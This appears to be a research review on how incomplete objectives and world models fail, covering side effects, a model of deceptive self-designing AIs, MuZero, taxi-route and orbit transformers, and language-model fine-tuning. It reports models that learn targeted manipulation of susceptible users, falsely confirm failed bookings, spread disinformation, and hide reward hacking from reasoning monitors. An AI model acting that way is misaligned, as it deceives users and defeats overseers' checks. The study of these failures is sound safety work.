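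Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score does not solve this problem, since it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This is wrong as a general claim, because true value on the website is also a single number, and a program that maximized it would choose equal shares. A single score can work if it responds correctly to everything important. Such a score is hard to build, but not because it is a single number.

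They also identify exceptions. The evaluator might cover everything that matters, as formal verification can in some narrow technical tasks. The neglect is also less severe if effort on checked aspects improves unchecked ones, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They conjecture, but do not prove, that beyond some level of capability an agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

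### Side effects and their remedies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls harm outside the task a negative side effect. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its developers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

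One remedy is an impact penalty, which takes points from the robot for changing its environment. If the penalty measures all change since the robot started, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing things too. Developers can instead compare the results of its actions with what would have happened had it done nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is already carrying a heavy box. The main objection is that someone still has to define which changes count. A spinning fan, for example, is always changing if the robot tracks the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

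Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal version, in which the robot leaves every unscored attribute exactly as it was. Any increase in its score is then a real improvement, but there may be no way to increase it. The website, for example, would still have only the original 20 units to split between revenue and engagement, and the current split is already the best one.

The ideal version works better if people keep changing the score. Suppose the designers first score only revenue and variety, which start at 10 and 40 units. The program evens them out at 25 each, and the true value rises to 19.49. The designers then score engagement and well-being instead, and the true value reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method generally leads to the best possible state if people always score the attributes whose increase they would value most and least per unit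 of resources. People must therefore know the current level of every attribute, including those that are hard to measure. The program must also leave the unscored attributes alone and not interfere when people change its score.

Another remedy is to penalize the robot for making future tasks impossible. It then has a reason to go around the vase, since nobody can put flowers in a broken one. The main objection is that people often use things up on purpose. The robot might stop someone from eating the last sandwich so that it could be served later. Developers could exempt whatever would have happened without the robot, but the robot would then have to predict what people were going to do. The penalty also doesn't cover the many harms, such as frightening someone, that leave every future task possible.

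Amodei and colleagues discuss penalizing a robot for gaining influence over its environment. They point out that a common measure of influence counts how many different results an agent can choose between, not how much those results matter, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit. The penalty might also lead a robot to break a vase immediately so that it no longer has the power to break it later.

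Developers can also have the system treat the stated objective as evidence of what they want rather than as a complete statement of it. Suppose that going around the vase loses the robot 2 points, and that it estimates a 10% chance that the vase is worth 50 points to somebody. Knocking it over has an expected loss of 5 points, so the robot goes around. If it put the chance at 1%, the expected loss would be 0.5 points and it would break the vase. The main objection is that the robot's choice depends on these starting probabilities, which developers have to find a way to set. If the system gives no weight to the possibility that people care about vases, its uncertainty about other things won't protect the vase. Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that practical systems were still far from having rich enough models of people's interests.

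### Objectives about outcomes

Some failures happen because a score depends on what a system observes. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses an extreme version from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which an agent has a "delusion box" that can replace its observations with any others. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box to show itself the maximum reward.

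Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent that aims only to predict its next observation, because the box can make its observations perfectly predictable. Rewarding predictive accuracy therefore does not ensure that an agent understands the world if the agent can control what it sees. Ordinary training on a fixed set of records avoids this problem because the system can't change the records.

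Hibbard's solution bases the agent's objective on the state of the world. The agent first learns a world model from its actions and observations, then uses the model to estimate how well things are going. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

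In his first example, the world has three on-off variables that follow a pattern, with a 1% chance of a deviation at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and earns a point whenever it correctly names the third, which it can work out from earlier observations. It can also overwrite its observations, but then it would have to rely on the pattern and would be right at most 99% of the time, and less often the longer it went without looking. It therefore has a reason not to overwrite them. An agent with an objective about outcomes needs an accurate world model both to choose its actions and to tell whether they worked.

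Hibbard's solution gives accuracy a larger role than Bakin's proposal does, but the model only has to be accurate about what the objective refers to. The solution also creates a difficulty, because developers have to specify the objective before the agent has learned its model. An objective such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model contains something that corresponds to John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep looking. Hibbard supports his solution with examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would have no further reason to observe.

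An objective about real outcomes can still be incomplete. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a corporate AI that understands society better than any human and is told to maximize profits. It will commit harmful acts if it can calculate how to escape the legal consequences. If the objective is instead based on human values, the AI might change those values so that people approve of the results. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes by the values people hold at a different time from the outcomes.

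### AI systems that design their successors

Deception can be useful to a system whose success depends on human judgment. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. This allocation determines how many descendants a system has, which is its fitness. A successor may have little in common with its designer, so evolution here does not rely on small random mutations.

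Fitness doesn't necessarily rise in this model, because systems might design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it. These locked copies keep successful designs from disappearing.

He next supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts:

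fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deceiving evaluators

If the two parts also evolve independently, both approach their highest reachable levels. For example, suppose two locked lines of equally capable systems start with equal shares of the population. The honest line has a fitness of 10, and the deceptive line has 11 because it makes a slightly better impression. After 50 generations, the deceptive line is about 117 times as large as the honest one and makes up more than 99% of their combined population, even if nobody wants deception.

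The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that deception always benefits the system. If evaluators caught deceptive systems often enough and cut off their computing power, deception would be a net disadvantage and selection would favor honesty. The model also leaves out communication between systems and any change in how humans respond to the systems.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges, though he accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the test. It would also limit the score to what developers can test automatically, which on the website would favor counting ad revenue over community well-being. Harris also shows that high average fitness is not enough if a single bad system could cause a catastrophe.

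### Failures that better predictions would cure

Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective from accidents caused by the system not knowing enough. The second kind includes a cleaning robot putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting, or using office cleaning methods on a factory floor where they are dangerous. If the robot's objective already counts the damage, accurate predictions would prevent both accidents.

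In the broken vase case, by contrast, the robot may predict the collision perfectly and go ahead because its score doesn't count vases. Better predictions would not help there or on the website, and they would make the grid agent more dangerous. The robot that covers up messes so that its camera can't see them is an intermediate case. A better world model helps it fool the camera if its score depends on what the camera records, but helps it clean properly if its objective concerns the mess itself.

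Accuracy can also help when developers know what they want but cannot check it often enough. Amodei and colleagues' robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the owner about every object. If it can predict the owner's answer, it needs to ask less often.

Most remedies for side effects depend on an accurate world model, even where accuracy alone does not prevent the side effects. An impact penalty protects the vase only if the robot predicts that it will hit the vase. If developers train the robot's world model only for moving boxes, as value equivalence permits, the model may leave out the vase. Adding a penalty would then do nothing until they retrained the model.

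Designers and evaluators need accurate information too. The website's designers can correct their score only if they notice that well-being is falling, and evaluators can keep deception from being rewarded only if they detect it.

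## Experiments on models that do the task but get the world wrong

A system can score well on its task while its world model is badly wrong, and people may not notice until the task or the surroundings change. Researchers have looked for such errors in a game-playing program and in networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits.

### MuZero on unfamiliar plans

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi and set new records on Atari video games. It planned with a model it learned from play, while its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the true rules of each game. DeepMind trained MuZero's model to predict the reward, the value of a position, and the policy, meaning the moves that MuZero's search would favor. The model did not have to predict what the board or screen would look like, so its training roughly follows the principle of value equivalence.

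In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a sample of situations, they compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward for every possible sequence of the next few actions. The predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Even for the agent's own policy, the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead. Training for value equivalence therefore did not produce value-equivalent models, even for the behavior that generated their training data.

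This limits what planning can achieve, because an agent improves by finding plans that differ from its current behavior. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents adopted later.

The agents still performed well, partly because of how MuZero searches. A separate network first gives each action a prior, which is a probability that reflects how promising the action looks. The search then decides what to examine next by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value:

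bonus = c × prior × √(visits to all actions) / (1 + visits to this action)

A visit is one examination of an action, and c is about 1.25. After 100 visits, an untried action gets a bonus of 0.13 if its prior is 1%, compared with 3.1 if its prior is 25%, as it would be if four actions had equal priors. The search therefore spends most of its time on actions the agent already favors, which are also those its model predicts best.

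He and colleagues exposed the errors by giving every action the same prior and removing the network that estimates the value of positions, so that the search depended on the model alone. The search then failed completely at landing and Breakout, and did much worse at balancing the pole than a search that used the true rules. When they restored the usual priors, planning with the model did somewhat better than the priors alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout.

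These errors did limited harm to performance on the tasks. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, and likewise found that its model became less accurate over longer simulations. MuZero still played well because planning corrected for the errors. A developer could reasonably accept such a model for a game whose rules and goal never change.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested how well MuZero handles changes to its environment or its task. After training on 500 levels of each of 16 video games, MuZero did better on new levels than a similar program that had no model. It improved further when it was also trained to predict future images or its own future internal states. The same additions helped less when a simulated robot arm faced tasks with new reward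 functions, so learning to predict more of the environment did not reliably prepare MuZero for new tasks.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network could learn a street map from directions alone. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides. They calculated the shortest route for each ride to make one training set, and generated random walks through the streets to make another. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far.

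On new trips, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, and nearly every turn it predicted was legal. But legal moves are weak evidence of a good world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

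They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

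Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of trips that still followed a valid route to the destination:

| Chance of replacing each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 68% of trips of that length would have no replaced turn. The first network's 69% is therefore about what it would score if it never recovered from a detour.

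Both networks learned from the same prediction loss, so the study does not compare prediction loss with decision loss. The main difference was that one network trained on shortest routes, which contain only what the task requires, and the other on random walks, which also include turns that no efficient driver would take. The random-walk network was also larger and saw many more routes, but size alone does not explain its advantage. A third network, as large as the random-walk network but trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, completed only 52% of trips at a 1% chance of detours and 3% at a 10% chance.

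Experiments with the board game Othello had a similar result. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly.

### Inside the taxi networks

A map drawn from a network's routes can be incoherent even if the network's internal map is coherent, just as a driver with a perfect map can take wrong turns after losing track of where the car is. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and concluded that its main problem was losing track of its position.

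The researchers averaged the network's internal activity at each intersection to get a marker for it. The markers let them identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In another test, they correctly identified which intersection a street led to in 89% of cases. They also edited the activity so that it encoded a neighboring intersection. For 94% of intersections, the network then usually chose the right turn for the new position, so it was using the map.

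The errors came from overlap between the markers, more than 4,500 of which share a space with about 244 main dimensions. On long, unusual trips, the marker for the current intersection weakens and the marker for a different one can become stronger, which can lead to an illegal turn. Situations at least 60 turns into a trip, with at least 20 turns to go, made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct marker after every turn, success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

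This rebuttal does not hold for the network trained on shortest routes. With the same methods, the researchers could reliably read its position at only 13% of intersections and recover 24% of its streets, and it completed none of the severe detour trips. It did have some information about position, since Vafa and colleagues had located it 91% of the time with a trained classifier. It also represented the direction of the destination, with a typical error of about 26 degrees. This information was evidently enough for efficient trips but not for detours.

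Changes to training can improve a network's map of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random walks, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state. This raised the share of recoverable streets from 82% to 95%, but success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a network trained on shortest routes handled occasional detours better when it learned to predict several turns at once. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparisons, however, the choice of data had the largest effect.

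### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to problems other than orbits. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like this law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

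They then trained the network a little further to predict forces. If it had already learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions for our solar system were poor. The researchers next trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for formulas that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

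This comparison is partly unfair. A planet's mass affects the force on it but barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not infer from the orbits the masses that the simpler model was given. But the network also failed where this problem does not arise. In the test on our solar system, the researchers had rescaled the forces along each orbit, so the planet's mass did not matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits depend on both masses. That network's implied law still omitted one mass and had the wrong dependence on distance.

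In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighboring positions were as unrelated as those for distant ones, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

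They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how well a simple linear formula could extract different quantities from its internal activity. A score of 1 means perfect extraction:

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network's method was closer to Newton's when it was given a short history of the orbit, and closer to Kepler's when it was given a long one. The Kepler-like network predicted orbits more accurately because the longer history made it less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by their accuracy at this task would therefore pick the one that represented force less precisely.

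Liu and colleagues expect the Newton-like network to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Their simulations were also simpler, since the sun always had the same mass, and force depended only on the planet's position. Their method finds only quantities the researchers already know to look for, so it would be less useful for discovering an unknown law.

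### Maps that nobody asked for

Training for a task can also produce a sound world model. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point inside simulated copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own movement. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and they were not explicitly designed or trained to build a map.

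The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never encountered. Agents without memory almost always failed. The researchers could extract a fairly detailed map of the open floor from an agent's memory. They also copied the memory of an agent that had completed a trip into a second agent making the same trip. The second agent did far better than it would have without the memory and skipped the first agent's dead ends.

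The variety of houses seems to have been essential. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest paths. It succeeded on every trip in that house but failed every trip in new houses. One would expect this from the theorem that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how their environment works.

The maps were still selective, since the agents' memories did not retain excursions that did not help them reach the goal. The agents also found their way by bumping into walls and following them, which only slowed them down in the simulation but could damage furniture in a real house.

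### How people simplify a maze

People also plan with incomplete models, and often do it well. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, later published in *Nature*, propose that people choose which details to represent by weighing their usefulness against the effort of keeping them in mind. In the researchers' mazes, each step and each represented obstacle costs one point:

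value of a simplification = −(steps its plan takes in the real maze) − (obstacles represented)

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, only two of which affect the best route, and that route takes 12 steps. If the score drops by one for each step and each obstacle represented, representing all seven obstacles gives −12 − 7 = −19, while representing only the two gives −12 − 2 = −14. Representing none scores much lower because the plan runs into an obstacle.

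In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 such mazes, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that scored higher under the formula. In a later experiment, the obstacles disappeared once a person started moving, so people had to plan in advance. Afterward they saw two locations and had to say which had contained an obstacle. The formula also helped to predict memory for obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best path, so people were not simply remembering what they had passed.

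Ho and colleagues also checked whether looking or moving could explain the results. One control group saw the same patterns for the same length of time but did an unrelated task. Another followed markers along a route someone else had planned. The formula still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. In another version, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to reveal the ones that mattered for the plan.

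Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out a problem with the theory in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. To calculate exactly how good a simplification is, a person would have to consider the full maze, which is the effort that simplifying should save. They propose that people start with almost no obstacles in mind and imagine a route. When the imagined route hits an obstacle, they add it and plan again. Their account predicted which obstacles people revealed with the mouse considerably better than Ho and colleagues' theory did.

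Chen and colleagues also asked people to predict where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. People accurately remembered the objects that the ball would hit, even when those objects made no difference to the answer. The theory based on usefulness predicted the opposite. At least in this task, people represented what they expected to happen, including parts that did not affect their decision.

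Simplifying can also leave out things that matter. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) found that people spent less time planning as a task became more random. Many of their choices fit a strategy of treating the world as predictable, much as the battery planner treated its forecasts as certain.

The people in these experiments can see the whole maze while they plan, so when the goal moves they can look again and choose different obstacles to focus on. The shortest-route taxi network has only what it learned in training, so it cannot look up the streets a detour requires if it never learned them. A machine with a detailed model or reliable sensors could make a new simplification for each task, and Chen and colleagues suggest that robots in cluttered places could build their representations step by step in this way.

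Access to the full scene also helps people respond to harm outside the task. Ho and colleagues' formula would leave out a flower bed that did not slow the walker down, but a walker who can still see it can replan when its owner objects.

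## Experiments on language models tuned for approval, sales or test scores

A language model learns to write by predicting what comes next in a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on selected examples or to raise a score. The score can come from users' approval, sales or automatic tests, all of which can reward false statements. Since 2024, several groups have tuned models for such targets and measured the effects on qualities the targets left out.

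### Thumbs up from simulated users

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and these ratings appeal to developers as training data because users supply them for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such ratings could affect Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

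The experiments used settings where a harmful reply could please the user. In one, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or turn violent, and rated it highly if it supported them. In another, people asked for help with a booking, but the tool returned an error that only the model could see. The model behaved well in both settings at first. Within a few rounds of training, its ratings had risen, but it was encouraging the therapy users and often telling travelers that their bookings had gone through.

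At this stage every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by limiting this to 2% of users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to tell them apart, and gave sound advice to the majority while encouraging the susceptible few. To see why, suppose that independent users rate sound advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0, while susceptible users rate them at 0.2 and 1. The average ratings are then

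sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788

encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804

The gain is small, but nothing in the score offsets it. The harm is also easy to miss, since a developer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

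Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behavior improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched to another form of deception. It stopped falsely claiming success and started talking people out of their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

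Williams and colleagues found similar effects in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but their users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad advice. They also concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real users would.

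### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models turned real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles into sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on them and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning version and, in one variant, to predict the comments as well.

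They measured the gain by setting each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items, where 50% would be a tie. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compare each message with its source. The table gives the results for the variant that also learned from comments:

| Task | Model | Contests won by trained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
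|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. These changes occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. A trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not penalize invented details. El and Zou point out that real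 people know other things and may punish fabrications.

The harms look smaller in absolute terms than in the paper's summary. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is the clearest result in the study. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation only from 2.3% to 2.4%. Even the 14.0% rise may be noise. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times, it flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them, compared with 2.5% to 2.7% for the trained version.

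Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism rose on average, but average disinformation in the campaign statements did not change. Whether winning an audience requires more falsehood therefore depends on the model, the task and what the audience likes.

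The gain in sales also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The evidence about harm relies more heavily on GPT-4o, whose labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 sampled messages. That sample is too small to show how often GPT-4o wrongly flags a message, which matters when it flags only a few messages per hundred. The study also lacks a control model trained on messages chosen at random, so some of the changes could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from competition.

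Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete scores concerns a system that optimizes its score as far as it can, whereas these models trained for a single pass over about 1,000 items per task. Most effects were modest, but that is weak evidence about what longer training would do.

### Warmth and factual errors

Companies that offer companionship or advice often want their chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making chatbots sound friendlier affects what they say. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

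The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. One warm model told a user that many vegetarian foods in shops "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one may describe coughing as "an interesting response".

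The gap between the warm models and the originals also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

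Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length the gap on plain questions was still 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training had not simply weakened their safeguards. The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Three models trained on these had error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than the originals, which suggests that fine-tuning on the conversations alone was not the cause.

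However, the rewriting changed more than friendliness. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the instructions, which asked for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs, and someone could design a friendly style without validation. The researchers also note that commercial developers may have better methods for balancing warmth and accuracy, and that messages combining a factual question with emotion may be rare. But the risk extends to deployed models. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy.

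### A dispute about the cause

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged the explanation in a replication, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of the replies. They trained another version on the original replies, a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had not used.

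Before training, accuracy averaged 65.7% across three models and three tests (trivia, common falsehoods and medical questions). It fell to 59.3% after training on the unchanged replies and to 59.8% after training on the warm ones, so the warm tone did no additional harm on these tests. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to distribution shift, since the models were trained on long conversations but tested mostly on single questions.

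Both studies could be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly ten times as many conversations as the cold control, which used larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their smallest model lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge, while the others lost little or nothing. The test format may also matter, because two of Shi and colleagues' three tests were multiple choice. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer in their own words, which leaves more room for a reply that comforts the user but is vague about the facts. Training the same large models on unchanged, warm and cold replies would help settle the question.

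Shi and colleagues also tried to raise usefulness and accuracy together. They built a smaller dataset from sources that resembled the tests and matched the tone to the subject: direct for math, firm for users with mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. After this training, Llama's score for emotional support rose from 3.47 to 3.57, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 67% on trivia and from 43% to 46% in medical reasoning. The share of answers in which it resisted a user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still agreed more than 90% of the time.

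The training that produced these gains also lowered Llama's success at writing code from 43% to 32%. The gains came partly from training on material similar to the tests. But they show that a warmer manner need not reduce factual accuracy if the model is trained to be warm only where warmth helps.

### Spread beyond the trained task

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has no obvious connection with the target, and a score based only on the training task would not measure that change. El and Zou, and Ibrahim and colleagues, both cite work by Betley and colleagues, first released in 2025, on models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Models trained on narrow, unsafe data of this kind also gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, including illegal recommendations and disturbing views.

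A very small change can produce this spread. El and Zou describe follow-up work by Turner and colleagues, who triggered it with one of the simplest adjustments fine-tuning can make to a network. El and Zou also describe a defense, tested by Kaczér and colleagues, that penalizes the model during training for moving away from its original behavior. The defense reduced the spread but also made the model perform worse.

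Williams and colleagues likewise found that when models were tuned for user ratings, harmful habits learned in one setting consistently appeared in related settings, and often in quite different ones. Yet standard sycophancy and toxicity tests often missed the change, even when every user had rewarded harmful replies. Testing a model on a few unrelated tasks can therefore reveal that harmful habits have spread, but a clean result does not rule it out.

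### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers also tune models for test scores, especially in programming, where a computer can check whether the code passes. A model can earn a high score through reward hacking, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for such shortcuts.

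In one small training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, which did not contribute to any released model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

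These figures imply a large increase in hidden hacking. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the beginning, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run, the researchers hid the model's reasoning from the grader, and the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it.

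Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. After Google's accident, such a finding is more convincing if it comes from inspecting the finished work than from reading the models' reasoning.

### Lost beliefs and unreported ones

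A false answer can mean that training damaged the model's knowledge, or that the model still has the knowledge but no longer reports it. The user gets the same wrong answer either way, but a developer must retrain the model to restore lost knowledge, while changing the instructions or incentives may be enough to make it report what it still knows.

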